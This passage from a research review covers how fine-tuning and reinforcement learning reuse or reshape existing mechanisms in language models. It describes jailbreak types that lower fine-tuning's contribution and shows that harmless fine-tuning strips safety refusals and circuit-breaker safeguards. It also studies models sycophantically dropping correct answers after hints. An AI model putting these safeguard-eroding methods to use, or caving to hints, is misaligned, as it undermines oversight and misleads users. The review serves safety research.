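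To solve those problems, the model needed shortcuts, which the researchers call macros. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, a macro contracts bae directly to a. The pretraining data contained no such steps, and the researchers could check every step the model wrote against the grammar. They tested the model on 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5%, 18.75%, 6.25%, 0% and 0% of them, from the easiest level to the hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

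The macros appeared late. For the first 5,000 rounds or so, training mostly strengthened single contractions. Macros then became more common and overtook single contractions at about round 12,500. By the end, most macros were repeats of ones the model had discovered earlier.

The reward didn't require the shortcuts to be valid. A model that wrote a false rewrite and happened to end on the right symbol got full marks. To see why false steps didn't take over, we need the arithmetic of the method, which has the name GRPO. For each problem it samples $G$ attempts and scores each one by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Suppose $n$ attempts succeed, and some kind of step occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Apart from a positive factor, the total push on that kind of step is

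$$k^+\left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right) - k^-\,\frac{n}{G}.$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, a false shortcut that occurs in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures gets a total of $2 \times 0.75 - 9 \times 0.25 = -0.75$, so training suppresses it. Rejection fine-tuning, which imitates the successful attempts, would copy the false shortcut from both successes. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared the two methods on the same problems. Imitation improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more false steps.

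The researchers also varied the pretraining. Macros appeared reliably only if the pretraining chains often contained several contractions in a row. When the researchers scattered the same total number of contractions, the advantage disappeared. So the model had to know each rule and also have seen rules applied one after another. As in the copying experiments, the arrangement of the pretraining data determined what later training could do.

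In this grammar a macro is a fixed string, so the model might have memorised a list of rewarded rewrites. To rule that out, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model, to simplify logic circuits with new variable names every time, which a memorised list of strings couldn't do. Supervised training first taught it to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the length limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four rising levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. It applied two macros correctly in all 42 circuits where they came up, and a third, which training had never required, in 7 of 9.

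### Studies that disagree

Other experiments have found much less generalization beyond the trained skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy above 69% on each, but that models usually failed on problems that needed two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares training on single skills with training on combined tasks in three open language models. Training on single skills didn't reliably carry over to combinations, but training on combinations improved them and mostly preserved or improved the single skills as well.

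These results conflict with the positive ones less than they seem to. Both studies show that separate skills don't combine by themselves, and the supervised model in the biography experiment gave the same result, scoring 35% at best. In the experiments where reinforcement learning did produce combined skills, the researchers had rewarded the model for combining them.

Researchers disagree about what a model must already know before fine-tuning can teach it something new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that a model can learn to compose functions through reinforcement learning if it already knows the individual functions. Their functions transform strings. If $g$ doubled every letter and $f$ reversed the string, for example, $f(g(\text{ab}))$ would be bbaa. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses 24 of these functions, gives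 the model only their names and the input, so the model has to know from earlier training what each one does. Yuan and colleagues also found that the habit of composing carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite result in a similar experiment. The model had to solve several small algebra problems in a row, each using the previous answer. If its supervised training had included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. If the training had included only single problems, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem on its own. The paper acknowledges the tension with the string experiments and calls the phenomenon nuanced.

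The GRPO formula suggests one reason for the difference. If no attempt in a group succeeds, $n$ and $k^+$ are both zero, and so is the push on every kind of step. A model that has never seen a chain may fail every attempt at chains of three to five and so have nothing to learn from. In the biography experiment, the model with separate skills answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions correctly before reinforcement learning began, so it had many successes to learn from.

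Studies also differ in what they count as "separate" skills. Cheng and colleagues used questions with two to five steps for every skill, so their model had already learned to chain facts from memory and to chain facts from the prompt. It only had to learn to switch between the two. In the artificial grammar, the model needed to have seen contractions in sequence. Both results are consistent with the claim in *Select and Improve* that some experience of chaining comes first. The string experiment may be only an apparent exception. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that it started from a large pretrained model, whose training text may well have contained compositions already, as seems likely for any large corpus of web text and code.

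This leaves a fairly modest version of the claim. Reinforcement learning can produce combinations that the earlier model would practically never produce, provided that it rewards combinations, the model sometimes succeeds, and earlier training included some chaining. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), an overview, reaches a similar view. It argues that reweighting can't explain all the gains, but also describes experiments in which training mainly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, while weak planning left them facing a "coverage wall" on newer problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) treats pass@k as too coarse for this debate and instead studies how, and in what order, a model learns to combine operations in Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

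### Whether a composition counts as a wrapper

Formally, a learned composition looks the same as a wrapped capability. A capability is wrapped when fine-tuning turns an old function $f_C$ into $g \circ f_C$, and this also describes a model that has learned to compute $g(f(x))$. Under this definition, $g$ can be an old ability too.

The further conditions exclude most cases, however. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper only when the old capability is weakly relevant, meaning that $g \circ f_C$ works on the fine-tuning data but fails elsewhere in the task. If a model learns to compose correctly on all inputs, the old capability is strongly relevant and $g$ is not a wrapper in their sense. A composition that works only for the practised chains could qualify, and the closest example is the supervised model that did well on familiar chains but badly on unfamiliar relations. Even then, researchers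 would have to find the few neurons or layers that carry out $g$, which is unlikely if $g$ is a complete skill spread over the network.

The definition concerns results that a linear formula can read from some layer while the network processes an input, but a model that answers step by step composes $f$ and $g$ through text. It writes down the result of $f$ and then reads it again to apply $g$. The model has learned when to use each function, and neither function needs to change inside the network. This is closer to amplification than to transformation, even if the old model would never have reached the complete answer.

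Macros are the exception, because the model goes from bae to a without writing bc in between. A probe could look for bc in the middle layers during that step. If bc were there, and altering it changed the answer, the network would be running its two old rules in sequence within a single step, literally computing $g \circ f$. If bc weren't there, training would more likely have added a new rule alongside the old ones, giving the network an ability that no layer had before. The third circuit macro, which training never required, suggests that the model learned something more general than single rewrites, but we can't tell from the written steps alone how it computes macros.

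## Whether fine-tuning also reuses existing mechanisms in large language models

The toy experiments lead to three predictions about real language models. If fine-tuning mostly builds on existing mechanisms, the parts of a network that perform a task before fine-tuning should still perform it afterwards. If safety training works as it did in the artificial language, it should change how the model processes dangerous requests but mostly preserve how it processes harmless ones. If fine-tuning adds a wrapper, the wrapper should be small and probably sit in the later layers. Researchers have tested these predictions one behaviour at a time, in open models whose weights they can compare before and after training.

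### Safe and unsafe prompts in Llama

Jain and colleagues repeated part of their safety analysis on Meta's Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, comparing each pretrained model with its chat version. They wrote about 50 short prompts by hand, used GPT-4 to extend them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts, and ran the evaluation on a subset of 100. Each prompt combines a task with an object, as in the artificial language. Some unsafe prompts concern hijacking airplanes or poisoning the environment.

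The activations for safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters in the chat models but not in the pretrained Llama-2. Both versions received the same prompts, so the difference in wording between safe and unsafe prompts can't explain the clusters by itself. Fine-tuning also moved the activations for unsafe prompts further out of their old space than those for safe prompts, and the effect grew with depth, as it had in the toy network.

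The result for the weights is less convincing. Throughout the network, the weight update from Llama-2 7B to its chat version mostly produced outputs in directions that the old weights couldn't reach. But if the researchers measured the same matrix as in the toy network, a random update would have looked similar, with a sine of about 0.79, because that matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 11,008 in Llama-2 7B. The Llama check also lacks a comparison network like the one that showed the safety update was unusual in the toy study.

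Meta never officially released a Llama-2 with instruction training alone, so the study couldn't easily have included one. The difference between the two sets of weights, ΔW, therefore includes both what the model learned about holding a conversation and what it learned about refusing. Jain and colleagues admit that this hinders their analysis of ΔW. It also affects the clusters, because we can't tell which stage of training taught the chat model to treat the two kinds of prompt differently. Some newer model families, such as OLMo-2, have public checkpoints from several stages, which would allow a cleaner comparison if the developers had kept safety examples out of the earlier stages.

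### How much fine-tuning contributes to an answer

Jain and colleagues compared groups of prompts. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, proposed a measure that works on a single prompt, the "tuning contribution". It requires both the pretrained and the fine-tuned weights. At every layer $l$ of the fine-tuned model, they also feed the incoming vector $x_l$ to the pretrained version of that layer, and split the output in two:

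$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \underbrace{f^{\mathrm{PT}}_l(x_l)}_{\text{pretrained part}} + \underbrace{f^{\mathrm{FT}}_l(x_l) - f^{\mathrm{PT}}_l(x_l)}_{\text{fine-tuning part}}$$

They then add up the pretrained parts over all layers at the last token of the prompt to get a vector $P$, do the same with the fine-tuning parts to get $F$, and compute

$$\mathrm{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert F \rVert_1}{\lVert P \rVert_1 + \lVert F \rVert_1},$$

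where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries.

Suppose a model has two layers and uses vectors of two numbers. If the pretrained parts are (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the fine-tuning parts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then $P$ is (3, 3), $F$ is (1, 1), and TuCo is 2/8, or 0.25. If the second fine-tuning part were (−1, 0) instead, the two fine-tuning parts would cancel and TuCo would be 0, even though fine-tuning had changed both layers. A low TuCo therefore doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning did little in the individual layers.

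The split is exact for any two networks of the same shape, however different their weights, so its exactness is not evidence of reuse. If fine-tuning had deleted the old computation in some layer, the fine-tuning part would be large and cancel the pretrained part. The relevant evidence is how large the fine-tuning part is on different prompts and what happens when researchers change it.

Nuti and colleagues multiplied fine-tuning's contribution by factors between 0.75 and 1.25. In Llama-2 13B, a 25% increase raised agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the best factor for each subject gave a statistically significant improvement in 71% of subjects, though average gains were only about 1% to 3%. So fine-tuning's contribution can be scaled up or down without breaking the model, much as Jain and colleagues found when they scaled the weight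 update in the toy network.

TuCo also tends to be higher for chat prompts than for web text, as one would hope. In both Llama-2 models, a randomly chosen chat prompt almost always has a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen excerpt of web text. The result is weakest in Zephyr Gemma, where the chat prompt has the higher TuCo in 63% of pairs.

Three kinds of jailbreak lowered TuCo: strings of optimised nonsense, translation into languages with little training data, and long lists of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. In Llama-2 13B, TuCo for harmful requests was highest in English, followed by Japanese, Hungarian, then Swahili and Malayalam, the same order as those languages' shares of the web. Other models don't follow this order. In Gemma 7B, a request in Japanese usually had a lower TuCo than one in Swahili or Malayalam.

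Successful attacks had lower values than unsuccessful ones in most of the models. For Llama-2 13B, a random successful prompt had an 87% chance of having a lower value than a random unsuccessful one, but only 1.1% of the prompts succeeded, so that figure is based on few successes. In Llama-3 8B, almost no prompts succeeded and the measure did no better than chance.

This agrees with the toy result, where inputs that avoid a refusal barely activate ΔW, and it has a similar weakness. A model about to comply is going to behave like its pretrained version, so a small contribution from fine-tuning may reflect the compliance rather than cause it. Researchers could test this by amplifying fine-tuning's contribution on successful jailbreaks and checking whether the refusals return.

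### The same heads before and after

Researchers can test reuse more strictly by locating the parts of a model that perform a task and checking whether those parts still perform it after fine-tuning. They call these parts and their connections a circuit.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it on entity tracking. Each prompt places seven objects in seven lettered boxes and asks what one box contains. The original model gets 66% of these right, while guessing among the seven objects would give 14%. Of the fine-tuned versions, Vicuna was trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat were both trained on arithmetic. Goat's training used low-rank adapters (small added matrices that are trained while the original weights stay fixed), while FLoat's changed all the weights.

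To find the circuit, the researchers copied activations from a scrambled prompt into Llama-7B along one path at a time and noted which paths lowered the probability of the right object. After pruning, this left 72 attention heads. They then replaced the output of every other head with its average, first in Llama-7B and then, without adjusting the list of heads, in the other models:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
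|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with adapters | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0% or 1%. In Goat and FLoat, the old circuit alone did better than the whole original model.

The heads also kept their roles after fine-tuning. Some carry the position of the correct object, and others use that position to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying the position heads' activations from a prompt that asked for the third object into a prompt that asked for the first. The model then named the third object in the second prompt's list. The same test gave the same result in the fine-tuned models.

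Next they patched between models, running Goat and Llama-7B on the same prompt and copying the outputs of one group of heads from Goat into Llama. Copying the heads that fetch the object raised Llama to Goat's full accuracy. Llama's ability to use another model's activations is impressive, and it is good evidence that the two share an internal format. But the improvement may have arisen earlier in the circuit. These heads come last, so their outputs include any improvement made upstream, and copying the heads that transmit the position also helped a good deal.

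The result is closer to amplification than to a wrapper, because the model got better at something it could already do and nothing altered the answer after the model had computed it. The addition wasn't especially small either. When the researchers searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat directly, they found 175 heads, roughly the old circuit plus a hundred more. They counted all the MLPs as part of the computation without examining them, so they would have missed any change there. They warn that they tested only one task in three fine-tuned models.

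Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied suppression, which is closer to safety training. They used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic, and the average toxicity score of its continuations fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxicity. Before training, they had found vectors in the MLPs that promote insults and obscenities. After training, these vectors and all the other weights were almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. Many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the residual stream just enough that it activated the toxic vectors less often, and Lee and colleagues could make the model toxic again by reactivating them. The old mechanism survived, but the change was spread through the network and took effect before that mechanism ran, whereas a wrapper in Jain and colleagues' sense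 would let the mechanism run and then alter its output.

### A direction measured before training

Prakash and colleagues compared existing models, whereas Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, measured the mechanism before training the models. They studied how a model answers when a passage in the prompt contradicts information stored in the model, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they took the average activation on questions where the model followed the passage and subtracted the average on questions where it answered from that stored information. The resulting direction in activation space roughly represents relying on the passage.

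They then trained the model in nine ways. DPO worked best, raising the share of answers that followed the passage from 59% to 96% on questions like those used in training. Supervised training on conflicting passages gave a moderate improvement on a different test, and five versions of reinforcement learning gave little. To see which heads mattered, the researchers disabled each of the 336 heads in turn. In every trained model they examined, the eight most important heads included seven or eight of the original top eight. The top eight for a task of recalling facts from memory had no heads in common with these, so the method doesn't find the same heads for every task.

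Subtracting the old direction during generation reduced how often the DPO model followed the passage to 43%, compared with 70% for a random direction of the same size. For the model with supervised training, the figures were 27% and 67%. Both models fell below the starting model, which followed the passage about 46% of the time in a similar test. The subtraction therefore removed some of the model's original ability as well as what it had gained, so it shows that the behaviour depends on the direction but doesn't isolate the gain. Adding the direction to the starting model is a cleaner test. This reproduced 35% of DPO's gain without serious side effects, which is a substantial share for an edit found before any training but doesn't account for most of the gain.

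The starting model had also been through instruction training, so "pre-existing" here doesn't mean that pretraining built the mechanism.

### Several biases, one circuit

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), a later study with one of the same researchers, goes back to the pretrained model to examine how language models abandon a right answer because of a hint. A model that correctly picks C on a multiple-choice question may switch to B when the user adds "I think the answer is B." Other hints that work include a made-up earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example that gives the same question a wrong label. Researchers often blame alignment training for this behaviour, since human raters can prefer agreement.

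The four kinds of hint affected the models' answers through largely the same attention heads. The researchers ran each question with and without the hint, then copied the outputs of selected heads from the run without the hint into the run with it. In three of the five models tested, copying the outputs of eight heads restored 69% to 92% of the right answers that hints had overturned, while random sets of eight restored at most 8%. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect was spread over more heads.

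Gupta and colleagues copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into the aligned model. If alignment had built the behaviour into the heads, this should have made the model follow hints less often, but it followed them about as often as before. Because the copy covered only some of each head's weights, and the heads still received their inputs from the aligned model's other layers, Gupta and colleagues claim only that later training didn't build this particular circuit.

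Aligned models seem more suggestible than pretrained ones in large part because of the chat format. Four of six pretrained models hardly ever answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text they often gave in, and on matched questions alignment made four of the six models less suggestible.

The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no hints. In chat format, it then gave in to hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. These conversations can hardly have taught the model a new mechanism for following hints. They apparently taught it to use the chat format, and its existing tendency to follow hints carried over. Even without fine-tuning, placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the rate at which the pretrained model gave in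 from 22% to 69% on questions where an aligned model gives in.

In 12 of 13 comparisons, hints influenced the model more after the last stage of reinforcement learning than after the DPO stage before it. To locate the change, Gupta and colleagues ran each version with the other's attention patterns from the same prompt, swapping only those in six middle layers. The swaps closed 61% to 73% of the gap between the versions in how much a hint raised the probability of the wrong answer. This range covers swaps in both directions and in both model families they tested, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2.

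In Tulu, some sets of randomly chosen layers, used as controls, moved the behaviour as far as the middle layers did. The researchers noticed only afterwards that these sets included the layer with an especially important attention head. A second round of random sets, which avoided the relevant layers, moved the behaviour less than 30% of the way. The change in behaviour therefore seems to lie largely in how the middle layers direct attention. But most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, and the circuit played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

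### Damage that depends on the prompt

Gupta and colleagues found that the form of a prompt determines whether a model uses an old mechanism. A 2026 experiment on Qwen models had a similar result for an ability that fine-tuning had apparently damaged. The researchers had noticed that training a model on another model's answers to general chat questions often lowers its mathematics scores, even when the other model is stronger. They then trained on an equal mix of answers in the model's own style, labelled "mode A" in the system prompt, and answers from the other model, labelled "mode B". Afterwards, the mathematics scores fell only in mode B.

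So the fine-tuned network still had its mathematical ability, and the prompt determined whether the network used it. Similarly, the toy network could count a's after one instruction token but not after another. However, half of the training data was in the model's own style, which would have protected the ability in mode A. The experiment shows that a network can keep both good and damaged versions of a behaviour, but not that the good version would have survived training on the other model's answers alone. The separation also failed in one case, when the researchers trained all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and it got worse in both modes.

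### Tasks the starting model does badly

The studies of reuse have a selection problem because they tested tasks the models could already do to some extent. Llama-7B tracked entities correctly two-thirds of the time before fine-tuning, and the pretrained models already followed hints. If a model can already do a task, it is not very surprising that fine-tuning keeps the existing circuit. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, make this criticism of earlier work, including that of Prakash and colleagues. They chose mathematical tasks on which the starting models did poorly, such as finding least common multiples or continuing number sequences, and fine-tuned three models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters.

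Wang and colleagues score every connection between two parts of the network by its estimated effect on the answer and keep the top 5% as the circuit. The parts in the circuit stayed much the same during fine-tuning, but the connections changed at two to three times the rate. The new parts appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers hardly changed. They conclude that fine-tuning reorganises the circuit, whereas earlier studies had found that fine-tuning only adds to it.

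Some of this difference comes from the counting method. A part stays in the circuit as long as it has one important connection. If a head has ten important connections and fine-tuning replaces nine of them, the method counts eighteen changed connections (nine removed and nine added) but no changed parts. The ratio of two or three alone therefore isn't evidence of a new mechanism. But a head that receives different inputs and sends its output elsewhere may well be doing a different job, and a study that only checks whether the same heads matter would miss this.

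Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. They report that the important components changed a great deal, even in a gender task that the model already did with over 85% accuracy. Attention changed much more than the MLPs. This seems to contradict the studies in which the top eight heads stayed almost the same.

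Their measure of distance may account for part of the conflict, since it adds up the changes in every connection's effect. Before any rescaling, a connection whose effect doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 adds 0.6 to the distance. An effect of 0.3 that moves from one connection to another also adds 0.6. The distance alone therefore doesn't show whether a circuit has moved or merely become stronger, although Chen and colleagues also report that many critical components were replaced. The two kinds of study also examine different parts of the model, and a few dominant heads can stay in place while hundreds of weaker connections change.

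Their practical test is harder to dismiss. Many methods first locate the components that matter for a task and then fine-tune only those, in the hope of leaving other abilities alone. Chen and colleagues located 800 components before fine-tuning and froze the rest. This worked better than training the whole network, but no better than choosing 800 components at random. Using the circuit of an already fine-tuned model to choose the components substantially improved results on an arithmetic task. The circuit found before fine-tuning was evidently a poor predictor of which components would need to change.

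Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, found that the mismatch was worst for tasks that were new to the model, which makes sense because a model that can't do a task has no working circuit for it. They propose predicting the later circuit by first fine-tuning briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, to see which way the weights begin to move. They then extrapolate in that direction to estimate which neurons will matter at the end. This guided fine-tuning better than the older methods did, in models with up to 30 billion parameters. If the prediction works, the starting weights strongly influence where the new mechanism forms.

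### Which claims carry over

Of the findings from synthetic tasks, the reuse of existing mechanisms carries over best to large language models. Researchers have found attention heads and directions in a model before fine-tuning and used them to change its behaviour afterwards, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two circuits. But this evidence comes from abilities that the pretrained model already had, at least in part. Similarly, in the synthetic experiments, the networks that could already count b's kept their old abilities best, and those that had to learn a new count often damaged the old one. When a large model can't already do a task, fine-tuning probably reuses many of the same parts but connects them differently.

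The claim that safety training acts mainly on unsafe inputs is plausible for large models but unproven. Llama's clusters and TuCo both support it, but neither separates the effects of safety training from those of the rest of fine-tuning. Separating them would require comparing two models that differ only in their safety data.

The counting networks are a poor guide to where fine-tuning changes large models. Their wrapper was small and usually in the later half of the network. In large models, the arithmetic training roughly doubled the size of the entity-tracking circuit, DPO spread its changes through all of GPT-2, and the stronger response to hints came mostly from layers 10 to 17 of 32-layer networks. These results give little reason to hope that a model's safety training can be found in a few late neurons.

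The evidence is weakest for the wrapper itself. In entity tracking and hint-following, an existing mechanism became stronger or more active, while the detoxified GPT-2 mostly avoids triggering the old mechanism. The Llama experiments, like the toy safety study, didn't test whether the model still computes the answers it withholds.

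## How quickly large language models recover, and how they differ from the toy models

If safety training mostly adds a wrapper, a little further training should weaken it. This happens in large language models, even when the new training data is unrelated to safety. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model ordinary safety training and then trained it on school mathematics problems. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose by an average of 11.58 percentage points.

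Mathematics problems don't teach a model how to answer harmful requests, so the model could evidently answer them all along. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about a method meant to make a model forget everything outside one chosen field. After the model was trained on 400 harmless examples, about 40% of attacks on it succeeded, which suggests that the method had suppressed the harmful abilities without erasing them.

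### Refusals come back as well

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied this weakness in two open chat models and then tried to repair the damage. They gave some copies extra safety training, which brought the share of harmful requests answered in a standard test down to zero. Then they trained all the copies on harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests answered changed as follows:

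| Model | Extra safety examples | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |

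In both model families, ten safety examples brought the share back to 0% after the 100 harmless ones. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

The counting networks kept an old ability after learning a new behaviour. In these chat models, refusal was the newer behaviour, and it too seems to have survived after training on harmless data suppressed it. A model that has stopped refusing may therefore still have most of what it needs to refuse. The counting experiments did not test whether the newer behaviour also survives. To test this, researchers could revive the count of a's, then train the network on b's a second time and see whether it learns the shortcut faster than it did the first time.

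Guo and colleagues also looked for the refusal inside the network. They read each intermediate layer as though it were the last, to see which opening words it would favour. After the harmless training, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This is fairly good evidence that the refusal signal was still there and had been outweighed. In another test, copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. That figure is not very informative, because only a rescaling and the output matrix come after the final layer, so the copied activations almost fully determine the next word.

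The quick repair would be stronger evidence with the baseline that Jain and colleagues used, but this study didn't measure how many safety examples a model needs if it has never learned to refuse. Refusing is easy to learn, and if ten examples were also enough for such a model, the quick repair wouldn't show that anything had survived. The copies with 256 extra examples don't provide this baseline, because they started from a model that already refused about 94% of the harmful requests.

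The training also damaged abilities other than refusal. Llama's score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 harmless examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score hardly changed during the repair, but such exams usually only compare the probabilities of a few given answers, so a model that refused every open-ended request could still pass them.

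### A control that never saw the material

The large-model counterpart of a network that has never counted a's is a model whose pretraining data lacked the relevant material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and, for the others, removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological threats. The stricter filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a word list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The looser filter used a classifier late in training to put harmless documents back.

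They tested the models on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Before any retraining, the scores were:

| Pretraining data | Threat-related, multiple choice | Threat-related, each answer scored alone | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Looser filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

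On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had almost no knowledge of the material tested. Their general knowledge was still about the same as the normal model's.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this retraining, which used about 300 million tokens. Further training could consistently undo existing safeguards for normally pretrained models within several hundred steps. The researchers put the advantage of filtering at more than tenfold.

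This comparison is better evidence about wrappers than recovery speed alone, which may only reflect a general ability to learn. The filtered and unfiltered models have the same architecture, the same amount of training and mostly the same data. If the suppressed model regains the knowledge in a few hundred steps and the filtered one doesn't in 10,000, general learning ability can't explain the difference, so the suppressed model must have kept something from the documents that the filtered one was never trained on.

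A second test used no threat-related text for fine-tuning. The researchers took the normal model and applied circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains small adapters to push the activations for threat-related text away from their usual directions. They then fine-tuned this model and the filtered ones on Wikipedia articles. The safeguard rapidly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed where they were. General encyclopedia text could hardly have taught the first model the missing answers, so they must have been in its weights. Similarly, Marosi and Antal's chess models recovered a skill from games that contained no examples of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines a model as having forgotten something if it behaves like one retrained without the data, and reports that models that have supposedly forgotten content tend to recover it after training on separate, harmless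 text.

The control has limits. The unfiltered model scored only 11 to 18 points above guessing, so there wasn't much knowledge to suppress or regain. The retraining was also short, using about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. In the counting networks, the slowest recovery took 1.5% as many steps as the longest pretraining. Like the toy controls, filtered models can't show whether a suppressed model has a working ability or only weights close to those that would produce it.

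### Why filtered models sometimes catch up quickly

The results for smaller models are less clear. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and then trained the models on medical papers. A 1-billion-parameter model needed only about 100,000 tokens to predict medical papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. That is about 0.0005% of its pretraining tokens, and about 1/3,000 of the text that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted.

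The two studies probably measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs specific facts to answer questions about them. The quality of the filter also matters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares data filtering to RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on an unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU models to catch up on medical text. Models trained with individual medical words and phrases hidden throughout the data needed 13 times as many. The first figure alone would make suppressed and absent knowledge look nearly the same.

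Glarou and Jaggi also trained models on the filtered data while suppressing medical knowledge. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At 1 billion parameters, such a model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as the model with filtering alone. Neither model had learned medicine from those documents, so the difference in speed must come from the suppression, not from how much old knowledge was left. Suppression also explains why Luo and colleagues' grammar networks were slow to relearn certain rules.

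### More parameters and more tasks

Even where large models recover as the toy networks did, the details may differ. The most obvious difference is size, as the chat models Guo and colleagues tested had more than 2,000 times as many parameters as the counting networks. They also handled an unknown number of tasks rather than five families of tasks.

Suppression seems easier to undo in larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that the larger ones needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up on medicine. This share fell faster with size for the RMU models than for the filtered ones. If the trend continues, removing wrappers from very large models should take a smaller share of pretraining compute than the toy results suggest.

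The number of tasks probably matters for a different reason. A fact or skill in a large model is connected to many others, so training can't easily delete it without harming them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested a related idea in models that handle both images and text, comparing real faces and landmarks the models knew from pretraining with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Unlearning removed the invented ones much faster. The paper attributes this to synthetic facts being relatively isolated, but the models had also learned them later, which could matter just as much. Counting a's is an isolated skill too, so the toy networks may make deletion look easier than it is in practice.

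Researchers could separate the two effects by training counting networks at several sizes, each with 5, 50 and 500 families of tasks. They would then fine-tune them all the same way and compare each with a network of the same size that had learned everything except counting a's.

### More training after pretraining

Fine-tuning usually added about 5% to the counting networks' longest pretraining run. This was a lot by the standards of 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million GPU hours as post-training, or 0.2%.

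Some recent models are at the other extreme. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. According to its 2026 announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the compute went to additional training and reinforcement learning. That share may grow further, since *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found in controlled experiments that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total compute budget. Learning rates after pretraining also vary widely, as the settings published by Liu and colleagues showed.

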